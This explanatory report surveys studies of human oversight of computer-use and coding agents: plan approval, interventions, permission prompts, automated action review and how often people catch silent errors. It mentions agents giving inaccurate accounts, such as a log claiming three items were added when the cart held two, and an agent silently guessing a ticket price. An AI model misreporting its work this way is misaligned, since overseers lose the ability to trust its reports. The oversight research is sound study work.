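# How people guide and correct computer-use agents, and whether their corrections last

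## What does it mean to guide an agent that uses a computer?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading the screen and clicking, typing and taking similar actions. A web agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a browser. People use these systems to fill in forms, compare prices, book travel and copy data between programs. The agents make mistakes, and a person can sometimes catch them as they happen or find them afterwards. Guiding an agent includes advising it before it starts, correcting its mistakes, and writing a note for it to use next time.

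### The agent's loop

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. It begins with an instruction in ordinary language. The software takes a screenshot and passes it, with the instruction, to a model that can interpret both text and images. The model chooses an action, such as a click or some text to type. The software performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model judges the task finished and writes a final answer.

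Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action:

π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c)

Here g is the user's goal and c is the set of constraints on how the agent may reach it. At step t, the agent combines an observation oₜ with an internal state hₜ, which holds what it has kept from earlier steps, and produces an action aₜ. A person can influence most of these terms. A better instruction changes g or c, a message sent during the task adds to hₜ, and someone who takes over the mouse changes what the agent will observe next.

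The agent has only a partial view of the computer, which can cause trouble when a window changes after the screenshot or a permission prompt appears after the agent has settled on a plan. Chen and colleagues also point out that a click is a very small action with no fixed meaning, and that it can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive.

### One wrong click, and who could catch it

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) shows a web agent that had to add adults to a search on the travel site Booking.com but pressed the plus sign next to "children" instead. Suppose the instruction was to book the cheapest one-way flight for two adults next Friday. The agent opens the site, enters the cities and the date, and finds a passenger panel set to one adult. It correctly works out that it needs to add one adult, but it presses the plus sign for children and runs the search. If the site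 accepts the entry, it returns flights and prices as usual, but for one adult and one child. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure.

The person can first step in before the run, if the agent shows a plan. But the plan probably reads "search for a one-way flight for two adults", which is correct. The mistake is in a detail that the plan leaves out. Only someone who had seen this agent fumble the passenger panel before would think to add "use the plus sign in the adults row".

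Once the agent is working, the person can make an intervention, which is any act that changes a run in progress. The lightest kind here is a message, such as "You added a child, I need two adults." The person can also do a takeover, which means operating the software directly, and press the two buttons without explaining anything. Either way, the person must first notice the mistake. A cautious agent gives them another chance to catch it by asking for approval before paying. By then the passenger panel is several screens back, and the approval is useful only if the person reads the booking summary fairly carefully.

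After the run, the person can review the trace, the interface's record of planned steps, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. If the agent has already paid, the review will reveal the error but won't undo it. It can still help with the next booking, because many systems let people save a workflow, a stored list of steps that the agent receives with the task, and the person can edit its passenger step. In ReUseIt, a step can also carry an execution guard, a check with a recovery action to try if it fails. A guard for this flight might check that the panel shows two adults and no children and, if it doesn't, have the agent press minus in the children row and plus in the adults row.

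Written instructions and edits of this sort are guidance, whether they come before or after the run. Advice takes the least effort before the agent has done anything, but that is also when the person knows least about what will go wrong.

### Magentic-UI

Several of the studies on correcting agents used Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues describe in *Magentic-UI* (2025). The window has a list of sessions on the left, the agent's messages and a text box in the middle, and on the right the live browser that the agent controls. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns steps to a team of agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The software treats the user as another member of this team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user too.

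Work begins with co-planning. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then displays a plan as a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message, or have the system write a new plan. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered expressing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible, but decided that users would find them harder to understand. In their example of a useful edit, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent is about to search Amazon. The request is clear, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger and can change the plan to search there.

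In each round of execution, the Orchestrator records in a short progress record whether the plan needs revising, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should act next, with an instruction. If the plan needs revising, the system returns to planning and the user must approve the plan again. This self-check misses the passenger error whenever the Orchestrator marks the search step complete based on the results page.

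In Magentic-UI, co-tasking means that the user and the agent share the work during a run. The user can pause the agent, send a clarification, change the remaining steps, or take control immediately by clicking in the embedded browser. The agent can also interrupt the user. It is instructed to do its best with the other agents first and to ask for help when it is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule based on informal use of the system, because they had no data showing the right moment to interrupt someone. The rule doesn't help with the flight booking, because an agent that has added a child by mistake is not stuck.

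Actions are approved through a filter that the developers call an action guard, which is different from ReUseIt's execution guards. The developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the system asks the user to approve or refuse it. Scrolling is labeled never irreversible and goes straight through. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so a separate language model judges each case. It would very likely allow a click on the plus button in the children row, because pressing minus undoes it. The filter is meant to catch actions that are hard to undo, but most wrong actions are easy to undo when the agent takes them.

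The trace appears as a series of banners, one for each step of the plan, with the agent's actions inside. When a step is complete, the interface collapses its banner to avoid clutter. This seems sensible for a long run, but by the time the flight prices appear, the click that made them wrong is hidden in a collapsed banner that the user has to open. At the end, the user can check the answer by reading through these actions or asking follow-up questions.

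Users can also run several sessions in parallel, with an indicator showing which ones need attention. Mozannar and colleagues think this is one of the keys to getting value from agents that are still worse than people at the task, because many agents can each make partial progress for a person to finish. They acknowledge that someone has to oversee all of this work. The indicator also responds only when an agent requests input, so a session with a silent error looks like one that is going well.

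Finally, plan learning lets the user have a language model read the whole trace of a finished run, including any messages the user sent, and write a plan for future use. The plan is saved in a gallery, where the user can inspect, edit or rerun it, or attach it to a new task. The system can also retrieve saved plans automatically if the user turns that option on. The remark about two adults is kept only if the model includes it in the plan or the user adds it.

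### Earlier teachable software

The idea of teaching a computer by working through a task with it is much older than language models. In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task step by step and the system turns the recording into a program that repeats it. PLOW, which James Allen and colleagues presented in 2007, learned web tasks from demonstrations that users explained aloud as they gave them. PUMICE, a smartphone system from Toby Li and colleagues in 2019, asked users about instructions it could not interpret. A user who said "if it is hot" would have to explain what counted as hot and show the system where to find the temperature. Liu and colleagues see two weaknesses in more recent web tools in this tradition: people have to put a lot of careful effort into each new task, and the resulting programs do not adapt easily when the task varies. Agents built on language models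 can start without a demonstration and cope with a pop-up or a changed layout, but they are less repeatable. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, so a user who has seen one run succeed cannot assume that the next one will.

### How reliable agents are in late 2026

How much people have to correct agents depends on how often the agents fail, which has changed a lot since 2025. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a standard test made up of fairly short tasks in real desktop software. Dong's own version divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where agents go wrong, and the same model scores 75.7% on it. Dong still finds mistaken clicks among the failures.

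Longer work is harder, and *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to the original test for such work. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, it has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each on average. The checkpoints allow two quite different scores. The strict success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The other score gives partial credit for the checkpoints it did pass.

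The newest figures from a laboratory are of the second kind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for a model released in November 2026, has these partial scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version:

| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

The top line is a partial score, so it doesn't mean that nine tasks in ten were done properly. A flight booking with the right route, date and price but the wrong passengers would pass most of its checkpoints but be unusable. Partial scores can be much higher than full-completion rates. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the third-party tracker Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists a partial score of 33.9% and full completion of 9.3%. Anthropic's table has no full-completion rate for Fable 5.2, but Epoch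 AI describes such rates as low even for frontier models.

The scoring is imperfect. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% were marked wrongly. In 10.7% of the runs, the scoring program had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If the scoring program also rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of Opus 5's failed runs on the original OSWorld, its score would be too low by a little under two points. The audit did not cover runs marked as successes, some of which could also be wrong.

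The kind of failure also seems to be changing. The *OSWorld2.0* paper attributes the failures of the agents it tested less to basic control of the screen than to losing track of constraints, overlooking information that arrives partway through a task, guessing when they should ask the user, and skipping verification. A person watching for wrong clicks would miss many of these failures.

Most studies of how people correct agents used weaker models than these. Mozannar and colleagues ran their evaluations in April and May 2025 on OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, Magentic-UI completed 72.2% of WebVoyager, a set of 643 instructions on live websites that are mostly much simpler than the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Findings about human attention may well still hold after the models tested are replaced, but findings about how well an agent obeys a correction are likely to become outdated sooner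 and probably understate what current agents can do.

### Three questions about a correction

The claim that correcting an agent "works" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

They might mean that the correction fixed the run in progress. In the flight example, the agent reads the message, removes the child, adds the adult, and still books a one-way ticket on the right day. The ticket type and date matter because an agent can follow a correction and get something else wrong.

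They might mean that it helped on later runs of the same task or a variant of it, which is carry-over. Unless the user or the system stores the lesson in a form that the agent will receive again, the agent will start next month's booking without it. Liu and colleagues built ReUseIt because users of existing web agents had to correct the workflow every time they ran the task.

Or they might mean that guiding the agent took the person less time than doing the job by hand, even counting the time spent watching, finding the error and explaining it. Mozannar and colleagues used simulated users to study the burden of involving people, which is a cheap way to begin but leaves out the effort of a real person paying attention.

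A hypothetical example shows how the answers interact. Suppose booking the flight by hand takes five minutes, watching the agent do it takes two, and noticing and correcting the passenger error takes another four. The corrected run then takes six minutes, so the person loses a minute even though the correction fully succeeded. If the correction carries over, the next booking takes only the two minutes of watching, and the person is two minutes ahead after two flights. If it doesn't carry over and the agent repeats the mistake, the person loses another minute on every booking.

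## When and why do people step in?

People who watch an agent work mostly let it continue. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines when they intervene. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded 400 runs in which 20 people used a web agent, and named the dataset CowCorpus.

Each participant did 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone and came from Mind2Web, a standard test for web agents. One of these was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants chose the other ten themselves, and 58% of those were searches for information, such as the price of the latest Honda SUV.

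The agent was CowPilot, a browser extension that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It highlights the button or field it is about to use, shows its reasoning and waits for up to five seconds (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025). If the user does nothing, it goes ahead. The user can instead pause or reject the action, do some steps by hand and then press "resume". In the developers' own small trial, people took 15.2% of the steps and 95% of the tasks succeeded. Doing nothing counts as consent, so a participant who wasn't paying attention looks the same in the data as one who agreed.

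### Measuring an intervention

Guo and colleagues count each unbroken stretch of steps that the person takes as one intervention. They don't count pausing to read the page and then pressing "resume", so they are measuring takeovers. They calculate four numbers for each user, pooling all of that user's runs.

Suppose a flight booking takes ten steps. The agent takes the first five and presses the wrong plus sign. The user fixes the passengers in steps 6 and 7, the agent searches and picks a flight in steps 8 and 9, and the user presses the payment button in step 10. If this were the user's only run, the measures would be:

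| Measure | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | human steps ÷ agent steps | 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Position | average of (step number ÷ length of run) over all human steps | (0.6 + 0.7 + 1.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77 |
| Handback rate | interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

A user who takes over to press the payment button isn't necessarily correcting the agent, since they may just prefer to make the payment themselves. But counting it doubles the frequency of interventions and halves the handback rate. These measures show only who was in control and when, so finding out why the user stepped in requires other evidence.

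It is also unclear how many steps the participants took. Guo and colleagues report 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps in the text of their paper. But their table gives an average of 1.6 human steps per run on the set tasks and 0.9 on the participants' own tasks, which makes about 500 human steps over 200 runs of each. The table also implies 2,640 agent steps, close to the count in the text, so only the human step counts differ widely.

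The appendix doesn't explain the gap between the two counts of human steps. Participants could try a task up to three times and submit the run they preferred, but counting the discarded attempts would also have raised the agent's total. The higher count may include raw browser events, such as hovering and scrolling, which CowPilot logs before a language model condenses them into actions. A count of raw events could easily be three times as high. The lower count fits the rest of the paper better. Intensity in the table is 21.6% for set tasks and 16.1% for the participants' own, whereas 1,476 human steps would make it 54%. The lower count works out to a little over one human step per run, but this may not reflect ordinary use because participants could leave out their worst attempts.

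### Reasons for stepping in

The participants also explained their interventions in notes after each task and in answers to open questions. Many were correcting agent errors. In one product search, the agent picked a location filter from a menu before it had finished entering the search. In other runs, it kept repeating a failed action until the user stopped it.

Participants sometimes stepped in because of their preferences. The agent might ignore a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, but participants also noticed preferences they had left out. Someone who asked for toothpaste might realize they wanted a particular brand only after seeing the agent choose another one.

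People also stepped in when the agent couldn't handle part of the interface, such as a drop-down menu, a captcha, a page whose layout changed or a page that didn't fully load. A few participants feared a mistake they couldn't undo, so they took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat.

Guo and colleagues give no counts for these reasons, so we can't tell which was most common. I'd guess that better models reduce some of them more than others. Trouble with menus has probably become rarer since GPT-4o, but a better model would still need to ask about the toothpaste, because the user hadn't decided.

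### Four styles of user

Guo and colleagues grouped the 20 participants by their four measures to see whether people differed consistently. They used k-means, which sorts data into however many groups the researcher requests, and requested four.

- **Takeover** users step in rarely and late, and then tend to keep control and finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users step in often and do a lot of the work, also fairly late in the run. They return control some of the time.
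- **Hands-off** users hardly ever step in.
- **Collaborative** users pick their moments, step in earlier than the others and nearly always give control back.

The researchers call these groups distinct and stable. But with 20 people the average group has only five members, and k-means would have produced four groups whether or not four natural types existed. The groups are useful for describing how people behave, but only a larger sample could show that most users belong to one of them. It is also hard to tell whether a hands-off user trusted the agent, chose easy tasks or wasn't watching.

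### Predicting the next intervention

An agent that could predict when its user was about to object could ask at that point and otherwise keep going. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction before every action. The model estimates

p(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is 1 if the user steps in at step t. The observation oₜ consists of a screenshot and a text outline of the page, âₜ is the action the agent proposes, and τₜ₋₁ is the run so far. The researchers took two openly available models, Gemma 27B and the smaller LLaVA 8B, and continued their training on CowCorpus so that they would answer either "ask the user" or "continue". They left out the hands-off users, who gave the models nothing to predict.

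Users stepped in at about one test step in seven. A model that always answers "continue" is therefore right 85.3% of the time and has no practical value. To get around this, Guo and colleagues devised the Perfect Timing Score, which they calculate for each real intervention and then average:

PTS = σ(C − α Σ dᵢ²) ÷ σ(1)

C is 1 if the model predicted an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it didn't. Each dᵢ is the number of steps between the real intervention and an earlier false alarm. The constant α sets the size of the penalty and is normally 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) makes a perfect prediction score 1.

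Suppose the user steps in at step 6 and the model predicts this correctly but also raises a false alarm at step 4. The distance is 2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, and the score falls to about 0.75. If the false alarm comes at step 1 instead, the penalty is 0.2 × 5² = 5 and the score falls to about 0.02. The formula therefore penalizes a needless question much more at the start of a run than just before the real problem. This is debatable, since an early question may annoy the user no more than a late one.

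The printed formula also can't be the whole calculation. It gives 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention, since that model has C = 0 and no false alarms, but the model's published score is 0. Presumably the researchers applied a further rule that scores missed interventions as zero.

The published rates fit a test set of 251 steps with 37 interventions, which makes it possible to recover the counts behind them:

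| Model | Step accuracy | Interventions found | False alarms | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "continue" | 0.853 | 0 of 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "ask the user" | 0.147 | 37 of 37 | 214 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B before tuning | 0.239 | 34 of 37 | about 188 | 0.187 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 12 of 37 | 55 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B after tuning | 0.853 | 8 of 37 | 8 | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the comparison is with untuned models that did very badly. Before tuning, for example, Gemma asked the user at almost every step. After tuning, it was exactly as accurate as a rule that always answers "continue", because its eight correct alarms and eight false ones cancel out.

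The tuned Gemma did learn something, since half of its alarms were right, compared with fewer than one in five of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and its lead in the timing score is only 0.010. That lead means very little, because adding two worked examples to Claude's prompt moved Claude's score from 0.293 to 0.149. One configuration of Google's untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the tuned Gemma by 0.318 to 0.302 on F1, a more common measure that combines the share of interventions found with the share of alarms that were right.

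The researchers also made a version of LLaVA for each of the other three user styles. Each version generally did best on its own group, except the one for takeover users, who had supplied only 11 intervention steps.

I think the training data has a more basic problem. The models learn when people stepped in rather than when they should have. If a participant failed to notice that the agent had added a child to the booking, CowCorpus records that step as one where the agent was right to continue. A model that predicted every label perfectly would miss the same errors that participants missed.

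### PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues then built the prediction into a working agent, PlowPilot. CowPilot lets the user inspect every action, whereas PlowPilot prompts the user only when the model predicts an intervention. They invited the original participants back, and the four who accepted each did another 20 tasks and rated the agent on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those from the earlier CowPilot sessions.

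In the study section, the average improvement over six questions is 26.5%. The abstract gives a larger figure, a 36.8% increase in how useful users found the agent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. Participants' ratings of whether the agent made them faster, which were impressions rather than timings, averaged a neutral 4.05 for CowPilot and 5.25 for PlowPilot.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to predicting interventions because the underlying agent was the same in both rounds, but other differences could also explain it. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the agents, those who came back may have been the ones who liked the first version, and they had already practiced on 20 tasks. PlowPilot also interrupts less. The general LLaVA model, from which the researchers made the versions for each style, found only 8 of the 37 test interventions, so users may simply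 have enjoyed having fewer interruptions. A version that asked as often as PlowPilot but at random moments would have tested whether the timing mattered.

### Oversight before and after the run

CowPilot's users were taking part in a study and had an action to inspect every few seconds. At work, people have more choice about when to pay attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about coding agents, which write and run programs and mostly work through text commands instead of the screen. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

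These developers did much of their guiding before the agent started. Some set controls, such as a list of things the agent must never delete or a file of standing instructions about the project. Others kept the default settings. Many also planned the work with the agent. They argued with its proposals, broke the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted.

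The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked tended to skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had already split their tasks into small pieces that the agent finished quickly. An unusually long run could still attract the developers' attention. Two of them thought fixing a run midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one of the two preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

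The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after the run. They reviewed more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line", while another was happy to let an agent work freely on a demo. They found reviewing tiring because they hadn't written the code, and because each fix could change other parts of it, so they had to review it all again.

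They had found ways to spend less time checking the agent's work. Some checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, which would miss a slip like the passenger error. Some accepted code if it passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When they didn't know the subject, they often trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

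The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the answers naturally fall into those periods, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge. The more informative result is that people did little during a run. CowCorpus measures only that period, so it may miss most of the guidance that experienced users give.

### How often people interrupt

Records of real coding sessions match the developers' accounts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. After the agent had finished a turn, about 46% of prompts contained a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. A language model classified the prompts,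 so the exact share is uncertain, but users objected afterwards roughly ten times as often as they interrupted.

The interruption rate stayed about the same over the months of the study, but that doesn't show how one person's rate changes with practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found in Anthropic's usage data that people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which Claude Code could act without any approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

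Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also be a different kind of person from beginners. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to check. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

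Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Because the largest group combines agent errors with facts the user had never mentioned, these figures can't fill in the counts missing from CowCorpus.

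The two datasets differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and the difference surprised them. Their volunteers are early adopters who may write clearer instructions, but neither source shows whether this explains the difference.

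### Approving without reading

Asking permission before each action guarantees people a chance to step in, but they rarely do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. They reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents.

Part of the difference is that people care more about what the agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, attributes about 70% of planning decisions to the user but only 20% of execution decisions. Users who showed more knowledge of the task delegated more at a time. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions on average, and a novice's to about five.

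A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an internal example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99%, although it blocked about 90% of overreaching actions in tests with artificial cases.

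Better evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users would probably refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. The artificial stakes are less likely to explain the decline, since they were the same throughout the session.

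Many users had already turned off at least some permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a type of command. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same at OpenAI, where people gave Codex full access because it asked for permission so often.

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer automated review in place of most approvals. In the OpenAI example, only 3 of the 720 actions still waited for the user. Anthropic made its version the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its other apps in late October. Anthropic's check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Like Magentic-UI's action guard, it would not catch the passenger error.

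## How often do people notice an agent's errors?

Users mostly have to catch errors like the wrong passenger themselves, and few experiments measure how often they do. In one small study, three of six people noticed that a web agent had guessed a price. In a larger study, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent errors that researchers had planted in an agent's code.

### Three tasks in Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three studies from Microsoft Research. For the first, they watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. All 12 worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, but none had used this one. After a demonstration and some practice, each participant ran three tasks at the same time:

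- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to the cart.
- Find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site and save their names and links in a spreadsheet file.
- Work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

The researchers wanted to see people divide their attention and chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers checked the results by hand, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

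| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium tickets | 12 | 10 |

These figures measure how often a mistake remained uncorrected despite the person's oversight. Some participants saw a problem but couldn't fix it, so the figures don't measure how often people failed to notice mistakes.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the agent's log, which listed all three items as added, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

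Most of the wrong recipe lists instead came from the agent not scrolling down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible. An omission like this is hard to spot in the result, since a list of five recipes looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the sixth.

### The guessed ticket price

The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old. The calculation itself is simple:

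saving = 4 × (daily tickets for the family) − (annual passes for the family)

In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If it overestimated the five-year-old's daily ticket by $5, the saving would come out $20 too high, because the family buys that ticket four times. The wrong saving would look as plausible as the right one.

Three of the six participants noticed the guess, but none of those three went on to get the correct answer. With only six cases, the true rate of noticing could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The result still shows that noticing an error doesn't always lead to correcting it.

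The task also involved choices that the participants hadn't thought about. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

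Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as errors only when the participant had specified something else, so stricter marking could only have made the results worse. They don't name the model for this study, but they used GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the two that followed.

### How participants checked

Four participants looked mainly at the final answer. Four others checked the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time, but it misses errors that don't make the answer look odd, such as a discount that is overstated by $20.

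Three people had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to look into them. One saw that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the point, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The trace discouraged people from looking further. Nine of the 12 participants complained that its text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened. This matters for people who leave an agent running and return later, as eight participants said they wanted to do.

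People take similar shortcuts with chatbots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users treated fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### When the user's idea of correct changes

Some participants changed what they wanted as they watched. Five updated their goal after seeing some results, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. Three wanted the output in a different format. Another asked for a comparison of several restaurants when the first restaurant's website had technical problems. One participant who received five of the six tuna recipes noticed that one was missing but called the result "probably good enough".

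The researchers adjusted their marking to match these changes. That was fair to the participants, but it means the error counts partly reflect what each person would accept. Like CowPilot's users, these participants discovered some of their preferences only when they saw what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as the models improve.

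### Planting errors in code

Measuring how often people notice errors requires knowing exactly what is wrong, so *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) used planted errors. The study tested a coding agent, not a computer-use agent, and its 36 participants reviewed short Python functions instead of clicks on a screen. Most of them rated their Python skills as intermediate.

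Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another and visibly wrong for the third, in an order that varied between participants. The code had to pass a test before the participant could hand it in. Correct and silently wrong code both passed. Visibly wrong code failed, and a comment explained the problem.

The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed.

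One participant never started the last silent-error task, which left 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case to see where the checking broke down:

| Stage reached | Cases | Dropped out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent error | 71 | – |
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 | 6 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 25 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 | 5 |
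| Recognized the error | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more errors another way, such as by reading the code and editing it directly. That brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

Nearly everyone made some extra effort, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. Those who examined something relevant did much better, fixing the error in 26 of 40 cases. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tested this, and saw the code fail.

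Evidence alone wasn't always enough. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the error and didn't realize what the output meant.

### Why a general check can miss the error

The billing task shows why the choice of test matters. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, leave out canceled ones and subtract refunds. The planted error made it treat a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored refunds altogether. Here is how three possible tests would turn out, with invented amounts:

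| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a canceled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the refund test reveals the problem. The faulty code handles cancellations correctly, so testing one won't expose the error, although it is a sensible test because the requirements mention cancellations. Repeating either of the first two tests would make a person more confident without showing whether refunds work. Someone who checked only the route and date of the flight booking would likewise miss the extra child.

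Participants did best on the billing task, fixing the error in 9 of 12 cases. They did worst on a function that merged overlapping class times. It wrongly merged back-to-back classes too, such as one that ends at ten and another that starts at ten. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that error. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six errors the researchers planted, and it isn't a general rate at which people notice mistakes.

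Knowing the subject seemed to help. The six beginners in Python fixed 17% of their silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers is a concern because people may be most tempted to delegate the work they are least able to check.

### Confidence and effort

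Participants who missed an error were usually confident in the solution. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. First-round ratings averaged 4.30 when participants fixed the error and 4.12 when they didn't, so an interface that asked users whether they were sure would reveal very little about whether they had missed an error.

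Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the error and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding and fixing an error may have made them feel more thorough.

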